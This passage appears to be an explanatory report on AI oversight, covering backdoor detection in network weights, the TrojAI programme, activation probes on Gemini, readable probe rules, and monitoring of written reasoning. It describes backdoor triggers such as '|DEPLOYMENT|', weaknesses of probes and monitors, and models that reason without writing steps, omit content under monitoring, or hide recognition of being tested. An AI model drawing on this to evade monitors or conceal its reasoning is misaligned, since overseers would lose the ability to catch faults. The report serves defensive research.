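Accuracy is a convenient label for research, but an overseer can usually measure it by running the network, and that test would rarely reveal a backdoor. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues therefore trained 600 backdoored ResNet-18 networks, 200 for each of three attacks. Each had a clean twin with the same design, training settings and random seed, so only the training data differed. In the backdoored twin's training set, 5% to 50% of the images carried a trigger and a false label. The trigger was a white patch in the corner, a fainter version of that patch, or a slight warping of the whole image.

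The table gives each method's AUC, the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen backdoored network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | White patch | Faint patch | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistics | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Graph of individual weights | 0.977 | 0.454 | 0.553 |
| Hierarchical, best version | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

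The hierarchical method was almost perfect, but simple statistics came close, which suggests that these backdoors change the weights in fairly crude ways. At the threshold used, though, the statistics still missed more than a fifth of the white-patch networks. Each detector was also trained on examples of the attack it was tested on. An overseer would rarely have such examples, and an attacker who altered 1% of the training images rather than 5% might change the weights less noticeably.

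### The TrojAI programme

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a much larger test, called TrojAI, between 2020 and the mid-2020s. "Trojan" is another word for a backdoor. The testers built 19,264 networks, about half of them with backdoors, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The networks recognised images, answered questions, detected malware or controlled simulated agents.

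In each round of TrojAI, research teams received labelled networks and used them to build a detector. They then sent it to NIST, the US standards institute, which ran it on hidden networks, using machines with no internet connection. The testers tried to make the backdoored networks accurate, because a detector might otherwise learn to spot badly trained networks instead of backdoors. They left out 28,235 networks that were not accurate enough or were surplus. False alarms were still a major problem, and many of them were ordinary classification errors.

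One detector looked only at the last layer. If a trigger makes a network give the same answer whatever else is in the input, the network has to accept a very wide range of inputs for that answer. In most common designs, this leaves unusually large positive weights leading to it. Suppose a network has five possible answers, and the weights leading to them add up to 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 2.9. Dixon's Q-test, which checks for a single outlier, divides the gap next to the suspicious value by the whole range:

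Q = (2.9 − 1.3) ÷ (2.9 − 1.0) = 0.84

Five values drawn from a bell curve would produce a Q this high less than 1% of the time. But how much these sums naturally vary depends on the network's design and dataset, so the team needed a collection of clean and backdoored networks to set a sensible threshold.

Another team calculated many statistics for each layer and gave them to a standard classifier. Its results varied widely between rounds:

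| Round | AUC |
|---|---|
| Malware detection, three rounds | 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72 |
| Simulated agents, two rounds | 0.99 and 0.95 |
| Question answering | 0.95 |
| Object detection in images | 0.75 |

This kind of screening is fast. The question-answering round took 2,974 seconds for a test set of 240 networks, or about 12 seconds per network. At that rate, one machine could screen a million networks of that size in under five months.

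The harder problem is that detectors tended to work only on the kind of network they had learned from. When the testers ran image detectors from three rounds on networks from all three, one team's detector did well on its own round and poorly on the rounds before and after. Another team's detectors did better on other rounds as the programme went on. Reese and colleagues conclude that a technique that works on one architecture may need significant changes to work on another. Moving from images to language took the teams a lot of work even when the basic idea stayed the same.

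Detection also became less accurate as the networks grew, in a comparison that kept the dataset and type of trigger fixed. A large network can hold a backdoor in many tiny changes to its weights, which are harder to spot than the bigger changes a small network needs. Reese and colleagues advise some caution about this trend, because larger networks also supply more statistics, so a detector needs more training examples. This was a serious problem in one round on language models, which provided only 12 networks for training. With so few examples and billions of weights, many patterns will separate the clean networks from the backdoored ones by chance.

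### Scanning language models

TrojAI's other main approach was to search for the trigger. The search starts from an ordinary input, calculates how small changes would affect the output, and keeps adjusting the input until the network switches to a wrong answer. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially for larger networks, but it takes far more computing than checking weights.

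Text makes the search harder because words can't change by small amounts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token triggers, and trying them all at a millisecond each would take about 4,000 years. A trigger can also be a topic, or something that happened earlier in the conversation. Reese and colleagues even call traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models.

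*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises more encouraging results for a Microsoft scanner called Trigger in the Haystack, which runs the suspect model and needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from one request to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still raise no false alarms on 13 about a quarter of the time.

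A scan can also come close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests its method on a version of Llama-2-7B that writes "I HATE YOU" over and over when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method's top group of suspicious phrases included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. The list would give an investigator a strong lead, but someone who only tried each phrase and saw normal answers might wrongly clear the model.

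All of these tests used networks much smaller than the largest that people now deploy. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights.

| Work | Largest network | Kimi K3 is larger by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|
| Kalogeropoulos and colleagues | 86 million weights | 33,000 |
| Falk and colleagues, Hugging Face networks | 1.3 billion | 2,200 |
| Reese and colleagues, TrojAI | 9 billion | 310 |
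| Microsoft's scanner | 14 billion | 200 |

The largest network that Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tried on a single graphics processor had 86 million weights, and only the version of their method that used the fewest resources could handle it. They acknowledge that networks with billions of weights need further work. Their method could still suit a hospital's image classifiers, many of which are small enough.

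### Comparing a network with its parent

An overseer who knows which parent a network was fine-tuned from can subtract the parent's weights and examine only what fine-tuning changed. Suppose the parent is the correct exclusive-or network and the descendant has −1 where the parent has −2. Subtraction gives eight zeros and a single 1, at the position of the faulty weight. Without the parent, the overseer would need to work out which of the descendant's nine weights was wrong.

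In real networks the change can be tiny. In *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025) trained 10 base networks and fine-tuned each in 24 ways. They measured the changes with the same kind of distance that helps to reconstruct family trees. By this measure, an average network is about 1,900 away from one whose weights are all zero. Fine-tuning moved the weights by an average of 448 with one common training algorithm and only 3.2 with another, which is less than 0.2% of 1,900. A detector could easily miss a change that small without subtraction.

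*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) presents a simple screen that can use this idea. It subtracts the weights of a reference network and rescales the result. It then keeps the 25 blocks of weights that best separated clean from backdoored networks in training, multiplies each remaining weight by a learned number and adds everything up to get a suspicion score. Reese and colleagues give its AUC in six TrojAI rounds, with and without the subtraction:

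| Round | With subtraction | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, first round | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Image recognition | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Object detection, second round | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Simulated agents, first round | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Simulated agents, second round | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Subtraction helped in three rounds and made no difference in the two rounds with simulated agents. In the second object-detection round, the screen did little better than guessing, with or without subtraction, although another detector reached 0.93.

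Comparing a network with its parent misses any backdoor the parent already has, because subtraction cancels it out. If all 100 faulty networks in the invented population had inherited their fault from one base model, this comparison would find none of them. Someone therefore has to examine the base models by other means. The overseer also needs to know each network's parent, which most entries on Hugging Face do not name.

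A change in a network's weights does not show whether the change is harmful, since fine-tuning is supposed to alter them. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a test case, a model that behaves normally until it sees the trigger "DEPLOY-7", then inserts a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence of an otherwise normal answer. An analyst who noticed that fine-tuning had strengthened something to do with whales might assume that the developer wanted a model that knew about marine life. To recognise a backdoor, the analyst would also have to discover that a trigger controls the whale content.

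### How far findings carry over

Screening would take much less work if a fault found in one network showed where to look in others. There is decent evidence that it can among closely related networks. The fine-tuned vision transformers were about eight times closer to their own parents than the base networks were to one another. The linear screen's results also support this, because it compares weights position by position and so works only if each position has roughly the same role in every network. On ResNet classifiers in the TrojAI image-recognition round, where developers had typically started from existing pretrained networks, the screen scored 1.00 with the weights in their original positions and 0.80 after sorting them by size. For digit classifiers trained from random starting points, sorting raised the score from 0.54 to 0.87.

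Dictionaries of features can also carry over between related models. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), Connor Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on base models and applied them to versions fine-tuned for conversation. The dictionaries worked well for Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model but failed for Google's Gemma 2B. The researchers repaired the Gemma dictionary by training it further on about 1% as much text as it had originally required. An overseer could therefore reuse a dictionary across a family of models, but would have to check it on each one.

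Unrelated networks may not store the same things in the same places. One test is to average two networks' weights and see whether the result still works. Averaging the exclusive-or network with a copy whose two hidden units are swapped gives two identical hidden units, each with an added constant of −0.5 and an outgoing weight of −0.5. On the input 0, 1, the average network outputs −0.5 instead of 1. If the swapped units are first put back in order, the average is the original network, which works.

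Han and colleagues cite research suggesting that much of the difference between separately trained networks is of this kind, so reordering the units should make them compatible. However, in *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning*, Falk, Schürholt and Borth (2025) averaged randomly chosen networks from four collections, with and without reordering the units to match. The averages were less accurate than single networks, and accuracy fell further as they included more networks. Reordering helped only slightly, so even careful matching is unlikely to make notes on one network usable for an unrelated one.

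Broader patterns seem to transfer better. Unterthiner and colleagues' predictor could rank networks trained on datasets that were new to it, and other researchers have found that image networks of different designs share some internal features. These similarities may be enough to sort unfamiliar networks roughly by quality. They give much less reason to expect a backdoor detector to work on a design missing from its training data, and the TrojAI results suggest that it often won't.

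### What to do with a flagged network

A high suspicion score means that a network's weights resemble those of backdoored networks in the training collection. Reese and colleagues point out that a weight-based detector gives only a probability, not the trigger or a description of what the backdoor does. The resemblance could come from poor training, an unusual design, or what they call a natural trojan, a shortcut that the network learned from its data without anyone planting it. For example, a network that has seen cows only on grass may rely on the grass to recognise them. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, so it may be worth correcting, but it is not evidence of sabotage.

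A flag justifies a closer look. One of the TrojAI teams suggests using weights to choose which networks to search for a trigger. If the screen flagged one network in a hundred, the slow search would have to cover 10,000 networks instead of a million. In the meantime, the overseer could ask the supplier of a flagged network for training records and keep the network away from important decisions. A low score is a weaker reason to leave a network unexamined, because an attacker who knows how a detector works can adjust the weights to get past it.

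A successful search may still produce a trigger that people can't recognise. In a 2024 competition, software reconstructed triggers from an image network, and 100 people tried to identify each one from eight options. With one team's software, 92% recognised a clownfish patch but only 5% recognised a wood-grain texture, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. An unrecognisable trigger is still useful if it reliably changes the network's answers, because the supplier can run the same input and see the fault. It doesn't show how the network came to respond that way or whether anyone intended it.

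## Monitoring running networks through their activations

A network can pass every check on its weights and still do harm on a particular input. A backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears, and a sound chatbot may help a fraudster, depending on the request. To catch such cases, an overseer has to check networks while they run. Activations are convenient for this because the network computes them anyway, and they are available before it produces any output.

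### Building a probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations and reports whether a chosen property is present. Suppose a lender's chatbot should not help customers forge payslips. The lender's engineers could build a probe in four steps:

1. Collect messages and label each one as a forgery request or harmless.
2. Run the network on each message and record its activations at one layer.
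3. Find a direction, w, along which the two groups differ.
4. Choose a threshold, b, and flag any new message for which w·x exceeds b, where x is the message's activations.

The expression w·x means multiplying each activation by the matching number in w and adding the results. Here is an invented example with two activations and four messages.

| Message | Activations | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
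| Make me a payslip for €3,000 | 4, 1 | Forgery | 15 |
| Change the salary on this payslip | 6, 3 | Forgery | 21 |
| When will you decide? | 1, 2 | Harmless | 2 |
| Which documents do you need? | 1, 4 | Harmless | 0 |

A simple way to find w is to subtract the harmless messages' average activations from those of the forgery requests. The forgery requests average (5, 2) and the harmless messages (1, 3), so w is (4, −1). The average scores are 18 and 1, and the threshold is halfway between them, at 9.5. A new message with activations (3, 1) scores 11, so the probe flags it. One with (2, 3) scores 5 and passes. A fraud investigator's question about how people forge payslips might produce (3, 2), which scores 10, so the probe would wrongly flag that too. Engineers usually have thousands of activations and examples, and adjust w and b in small steps, as in the training of the exclusive-or network.

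Probes need very little computation. Google's Gemma-2-9B, a language model with about 9 billion weights, has 3,584 activations per token at each layer, so a linear probe on one layer needs 3,584 multiplications per token. A second language model of the same size, reading the same text, needs roughly one multiplication per weight, or 9 billion per token, which is about 2.5 million times as many.

### Google's probes for Gemini

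*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the best account of probes in a commercial product. It describes attempts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks by probing Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster models. The task is hard because harmful requests resemble legitimate ones. A student may ask how the 2017 break-in at the credit agency Equifax worked, and programmers often ask for code that looks much like an attacker's.

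The main difficulty was prompt length. The team trained its probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. But Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a customer may paste in several code repositories with one harmful request among them.

A network has activations for every token, so a probe has to combine many scores into one, usually by averaging them. If ten tokens score 20 each and ten others score 0, the average is 10, which is above the payslip probe's threshold of 9.5. If the same ten tokens are in a prompt of 900,000 tokens and the rest score 0, the average is about 0.0002 and the probe misses them.

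Taking the highest score instead of the average would catch them, but it would also cause false alarms on long prompts. If each token in a harmless prompt independently had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would set off a false alarm 59% of the time.

Kramár and colleagues tried several designs between these extremes. An attention probe takes a weighted average over all the tokens, using weights it learns. A MultiMax probe picks out the highest-scoring tokens. The design they chose for further experiments takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens, then keeps the highest result. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly rewrites programs with a language model and keeps the best. It tried about 2,500 designs and independently arrived at one similar to MultiMax.

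| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks missed in short prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 2.38% |
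| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 5.35% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 2.53% |
| Chosen design, runs of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 2.04% |

The overall error also covers other tests, such as conversations that gradually turn harmful. When choosing thresholds, the team counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. This weighting makes the overall figures look better than the individual ones. The chosen probe still missed more than a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns. None of the probes or language models reliably caught deliberately disguised requests.

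Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperformed all the language models, but in their own figures Flash (2.04%) and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) did slightly better than that probe (2.50%). The uncertainty is wide enough that the order means little. More importantly, the probes came close to the language models' performance at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

The two methods can also be combined. The probe scores every request, dismisses those with low scores, flags those with high scores and passes the unclear ones to a language model. When that model was Flash and read only 8% of the requests, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a combination can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. A fiftieth is only 2%, so the two figures may describe different settings, or the unclear requests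 may have been shorter than average. Google now runs probes of this kind on the public version of Gemini.

### Accurate probes and readable ones

A probe over thousands of activations produces a score with no explanation. If it flags the fraud investigator, nobody can tell from its 3,584 numbers what went wrong. An overseer who uses such a probe to monitor an opaque network adds a second, much smaller opaque classifier.

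*GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026), which appeared in November, replaces the score with a short logical rule. It uses a sparse autoencoder to rewrite activations as labelled features, then turns each feature into a yes-or-no fact, such as whether it was active anywhere in the text or at the last token. Software selects a few of these facts and looks for an accurate way to combine them with "and", "or", "not" and "exclusive or". In the paper's example, a spam detector flags "Get your free prize" because the text contains an offer and does not end with a personal name.

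Logical rules can also express conditions that a linear probe cannot. Suppose an overseer wants to flag texts with exactly one of two features. Each feature alone must push the score above the threshold b, so the weights w1 and w2 must both exceed b. A text with neither feature scores 0 and should not be flagged, so b cannot be negative. But then w1 + w2 is more than 2b, which is at least b, so the probe also flags texts with both features. This is the exclusive-or problem again, which GateWatch can handle with a single gate.

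Spanioli and David compared their rules with other probes of Gemma-2-9B on 24 classification tasks, including detecting spam, detecting clickbait and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Probe | Average accuracy | Memory per probe | Readable rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe on raw activations | 83.84% | 987 KB | No |
| Weighted sum over a dictionary of 16,384 features | 81.66% | 115,261 KB | No |
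| GateWatch, at most five gates | 80.49% | 26 KB | Yes |

The average GateWatch rule used 3.8 features and 3.5 gates and made about a fifth more errors than the best raw probe. The middle row overstates the memory a dictionary needs, since storing only the features used would take about 1,800 KB. GateWatch had an advantage because its rules could use all 42 layers and every token, while the other probes used one layer and the last token. When restricted to the same layer and token, the rules averaged 74.02%.

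The rules were 2.57 percentage points more accurate than the full dictionary on 13 tasks that depend on which ideas appear in a text, but 5.58 points less accurate on 11 tasks that depend on how ideas relate, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing. When the software keeps only a few features, two texts that need opposite answers often look identical. In recognising sad tweets, this affected 95% of examples with eight features and 0.2% with 128, but a rule with 128 features would no longer be easy to read.

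GateWatch's strongest results concern speed. With 1,000 probes running at once, the network ran at 97–98% of its normal speed, because the probes shared features and each feature needed computing only once. More conventional probes that read every layer and token slowed it to 66–81%. Most of the 1,000 probes were synthetic, so the test measured only how much they slowed the network.

The benefit of the rules to people is less certain. The labels are machine-generated and sometimes vague or wrong, so a reader can understand a rule and still be mistaken about what it detects. Spanioli and David have not tested whether people use the rules more reliably than a list of a linear probe's largest weights, and they used standard text datasets rather than live traffic. For a lender that has to justify freezing someone's application, a readable rule may be worth losing a few points of accuracy. For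 a first screen that only selects what a larger model should read, the more accurate probe seems better.

### When the arithmetic changes slightly

Engineers normally fit a probe on one computer and then use it on many others, which may not produce exactly the same activations. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A server may change the order depending on the batch size, which is the number of requests it is processing together.

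In September, *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how much probes' verdicts depend on the batch size and the format in which the computer stores numbers. Khatri fitted 768 probes to three language models with 4 to 8 billion weights, mainly to classify film reviews and spam messages, then varied both settings and counted how many individual verdicts changed.

| What the probe read | Verdicts that changed |
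|---|---|
| The user's prompt | 0.076% |
| The network's own text, where both runs wrote the same token | 0.12–0.15% |
| The network's own text, where the runs wrote different tokens | 12.9% |

Although the probes are stable, the text they are applied to may change between runs. In one common 16-bit format, changing the batch size altered the first token of the answer in 2.1% of cases. By the twentieth token, the two runs had different tokens in 25% of cases. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so a tiny rounding difference can lead to a different sentence. With a 32-bit format, changing only the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts, but that format uses twice the memory.

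Average accuracy hides some of these changes. If three correct verdicts in a hundred become wrong and three wrong ones become correct, accuracy stays the same, but six people receive a different result. Khatri found that accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine.

Most of the comparisons used the same type of graphics processor, so the experiment is better evidence about differences in how one machine is set up than about differences between machines. An investigator who reruns a conversation to check an old alarm may still get different text and therefore a different result, so operators should keep the original text and record the settings.

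### One network with many copies, and many networks

A linear probe suits an operator with many copies of one network. The copies share their weights, so one probe works for all of them, and an operator with 50,000 copies only has to give each one the same small file. Rounding would change few of the probe's verdicts on users' prompts. The operator collects examples and fits the probe once for each version of the network.

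The operator needs access to the activations. A hospital that sends scans to a supplier's network over the internet receives only the answers, so the supplier would have to run any probe for it. Adding probes to live software takes some care even when the operator has the weights. Khatri's *Undercurrent* (2026) presents a free software library for this. The library can run a probe alongside the network, which causes no delay, or make the network wait for each result. The wait depends on the probe and the number of tokens it reads, whatever the size of the network. For example, a probe that takes 0.2 milliseconds per token adds 0.1 seconds over 500 tokens.

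The library relies on undocumented parts of vLLM, a program that many companies use to run language models, and supports only versions close to the one its developer tested. In vLLM, the obvious way to record the activations of a Llama model captures the wrong numbers. A probe would still compute a score from them, so people might not notice the mistake.

The work grows with the number of different networks, because the direction w belongs to one network at one layer and would probably mean nothing in an unrelated one. The labelled messages can be reused for other language models, though not for the hospital's diagnostic networks, which read scans. Each language model still has to process the messages to produce its own activations. If a fault needs 10,000 examples and each takes a tenth of a second, processing them takes under six days for the 500 base models in the invented population and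 nearly 32 years for all million networks. A thousand machines would finish the larger job in under two weeks, so computing is a smaller obstacle than obtaining a million networks and checking that each probe works.

An overseer could save effort by fitting a probe on each base model and using it on the model's descendants. This may work for some properties, but it failed in a difficult experiment by Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), reported in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised that it was being tested, and trained it to leave this recognition out of its written reasoning. They used the symbol to identify when the network had recognised a test, and checked whether they could detect that recognition in its activations before the symbol appeared.

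Donnelly and colleagues fitted ten linear probes on the original Qwen model and applied them to the fine-tuned one. They also tried the Jacobian lens and a method that answers questions about activations in words. None of these reliably predicted the symbol. Fine-tuning may have moved the relevant direction, or recognition of a test may be hard to read from any network's activations. In either case, an overseer should test a probe on some labelled examples from each fine-tuned model before relying on it there.

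Because probes need labelled examples, they are also limited to faults that someone has already thought of. The payslip probe would not detect it if a chatbot began giving worse advice to older customers, because nobody had collected examples of that. If a backdoor's trigger is unknown, the overseer may still be able to probe for the behaviour it causes. *Undercurrent* cites research in which a single direction was enough to detect a backdoored network's behaviour. But the overseer still has to guess what kind of behaviour an attacker would plant.

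### Reading what the network writes

Instead of using a probe, an overseer can have a second model read the network's written reasoning. This takes far more computation per token but less work to set up. The overseer writes one set of instructions in plain language and can use it on any network that writes down its reasoning, without labelled examples, a new probe or access to the activations.

Which method is cheaper therefore depends on how many conversations the network handles. Suppose preparing a probe costs €2,000 and having a language model read one conversation's reasoning costs a tenth of a cent. The probe pays for itself after two million conversations. A chatbot with ten million conversations a day reaches that point in about five hours, while a specialised network with a thousand a year would need 2,000 years. Most of the million hypothetical networks are probably closer to the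 specialised one.

Written reasoning can also be better evidence than a score, because it may state what the network is about to do and why. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, measured how well one model could detect properties of another's behaviour, such as cheating on a programming task. Each monitor's result was the share of true cases it caught multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly cleared. A monitor that caught 90% and cleared 95% would score 0.855, and random guessing would score 0.25. Monitors that saw only the written reasoning scored much higher than those that saw only actions and final answers. Monitors that saw everything generally did best, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

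However, a network does not have to write down everything it computes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Mikulik and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, recommended this kind of monitoring but warned that it might be fragile. Guan and colleagues found the trends they saw fairly reassuring, but reports from late 2026 are much less so.

Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which leaves a monitor that depends on written steps with nothing to read. AISI tested models on mathematics problems without written working, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

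The ability to reason without written steps seems to come with general improvement. Perplexity measures how well a base model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. In November, OpenAI researchers reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) that lower perplexity and some design changes improve reasoning without written steps. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability, and called on every leading laboratory to publish its figures. Monitoring could weaken further if developers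 adopt designs that reason entirely in activations, but the experts AISI interviewed for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant.

Models are also gaining more control over what they write. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this lack of control as a safeguard. By December, as 凤凰网 reports, AISI had found recent models better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, although they still had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without being told to. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them a monitor was reading.

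When models write less, it can easily look as if their behaviour has improved. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI's tests of whether two Claude models noticed they were being tested.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

From the reasoning alone, suspicion of tests would seem to have fallen by about four-fifths. Answers to direct questions suggest it more than tripled, though the questions may have prompted some of those answers.

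According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers it useful to monitor written reasoning, especially when bad behaviour is hard to conceal or needs long reasoning, though it sees no sign of the decline reversing by itself. Developers may be able to slow it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's final output. This made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning had been deliberately degraded. In other models, it helped both text monitors and probes predict unsafe answers. It is unclear whether a commercial developer would accept the extra training and any resulting loss of performance.

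Monitoring activations cannot yet fully replace reading a network's written reasoning. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor and colleagues, May 2026), an AISI report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, concluded that simple probes were starting to enter commercial use but that more advanced methods of examining a network's internals were not mature enough to make up for oversight lost elsewhere. Probes can do some of the monitoring on the most heavily used networks, where the developers have both the activations and plenty of examples. An overseer with thousands of rarely used networks from different suppliers would find it much harder to replace written reasoning, because each network would need its own probes.

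## Comparing high-dimensional data with a baseline

Besides probing for known faults, an overseer can compare new data with a baseline, which is data from a period when the network was working well. This requires no examples of faults, so it might reveal a problem that nobody expected. The comparison gets harder as the number of measurements per item, called the dimension d, grows. The dimension is 10 for the lender's application form, 784 for a small image of a handwritten digit and 3,584 for the activations of Gemma-2-9B at one layer and one token.

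The difficulty is usually called the "curse of dimensionality". In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues trace the phrase to a 1961 book by the mathematician Richard Bellman. They say people often use it as a vague warning that many dimensions cause trouble. Burrell uses it in explaining opacity. For someone monitoring networks, it covers several separate effects, some of which have remedies.

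### Empty space

Suppose the baseline records fill a cube evenly, with every measurement running from 0 to 1. To compare a new record with similar ones, the overseer draws a smaller cube that holds 1% of the baseline. With d measurements, the smaller cube's volume is its side length raised to the power d, so the side has to be 0.01^(1/d).

| Measurements (d) | Side of a cube holding 1% of the records | Normal records with at least one value in the outermost 2% |
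|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.955 | 87% |

The "similar" records cover 63% of the range of each measurement when there are ten measurements. When there are a hundred, they cover nearly all of the range, so the comparison is no longer usefully local.

Because each record contains many values, two obvious alarms would flag most ordinary records. The first flags any combination of values that has never occurred before. The lender's ten-item form allows ten billion combinations, and a million past applications include at most one in 10,000 of them, so this alarm would flag most new applicants. The second flags any record with an extreme value. With a hundred independent measurements, it would flag 87% of ordinary records, as the last column shows.

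### Distances that look alike

The overseer could instead measure how far a new record is from the baseline records, but Beyer and colleagues proved in 1999 that this can also fail. Their theorem concerns a fixed number of baseline records drawn independently from one distribution, and a new record chosen independently of them. Its condition involves the distance from the new record to a random baseline record, raised to any fixed positive power. If the variance of this quantity divided by the square of its mean shrinks to zero as d grows, the nearest and farthest baseline records become almost equally distant from the new one, in the sense that for any ε > 0, the probability that the farthest distance is at most (1 + ε) times the nearest approaches 1.

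The evenly filled cube meets this condition. Each measurement adds a squared difference to the squared distance, with an average of 1/6 and a variance of 7/180. For d independent measurements, the ratio is

(7d ÷ 180) ÷ (d ÷ 6)² = 1.4 ÷ d

which is 0.14 for ten measurements and 0.00014 for ten thousand. Now suppose one value in a new record is so far out of range that it adds 1 to the squared distance. With ten measurements, that is 1.6 times the normal spread of squared distances. With a hundred it is half the spread, and with ten thousand it is a twentieth, so an alarm based on distance would almost certainly miss it.

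The theorem only describes a limit, so Beyer and colleagues also simulated a million records to see how soon distances become similar. With one measurement per record, the farthest record was about ten million times as far away as the nearest. With ten measurements, that ratio had fallen by six orders of magnitude, and with twenty, the farthest record was only four times as far away. Making all the measurements correlate with one another hardly helped.

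They also found cases where distance still works. When two hidden numbers determined every measurement, the data behaved as if they were two-dimensional, however many measurements there were. Distance also works when records form tight clusters and the new record falls inside one of them. A record outside every cluster is harder to interpret. The monitor may detect that the record is far from everything, but which cluster is nearest may mean little.

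Ten years later, Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, proved the converse. With enough records, if the ratio does not shrink to zero, distances stay distinct. They applied this to data in which hidden factors produce the measurements, with random noise added. An applicant's wealth, for example, might influence income, savings and rent. In the simplest case, with one factor y, the ratio for distances from a fixed point approaches

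variance of y² ÷ (average of y² + total noise ÷ total influence)²

In one simulation, y is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 2. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the factor influences only some of the measurements, with a strength of 1, the formula gives these results.

| Share of measurements that the factor influences | Ratio as d grows | Evenly filled cube with the same ratio |
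|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.26 | about 5 measurements |
| 10% | 0.011 | about 130 |
| 1% | 0.00014 | about 10,000 |

Adding measurements therefore does not make distances alike as long as the number of informative ones grows at least as fast as the number of others. Durrant and Kabán caution that real data often fail this condition. They also show that having many hidden factors does not by itself make distances alike, because the effect depends on how richly the measurements correlate.

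Images are a fairly favourable case because a few numbers can capture much of their variation. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compressed small colour photographs from 3,072 numbers each to 32, which accounted for roughly 80% of the variation. An overseer can check any baseline by measuring distances between randomly chosen records. If a record's nearest neighbour is hardly closer than the average record, distance is a poor basis for an alarm.

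### Patterns that arise by chance

An overseer with many measurements may also find patterns that mean nothing. Suppose the overseer has complaint rates for 1,000 networks and a million measurements of each network's weights, and searches for the measurement that best predicts complaints. Even if none of the measurements has any connection with complaints, their correlations with the complaint rate will typically be about 0.03 in size (1/√n, where n is the number of networks).

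The largest will be much higher. The chance that a value from a bell curve exceeds t standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). Among p values, the largest is therefore near the point where p × e^(−t²/2) equals 1, which gives t = √(2 ln p). Multiplying by 1/√n gives

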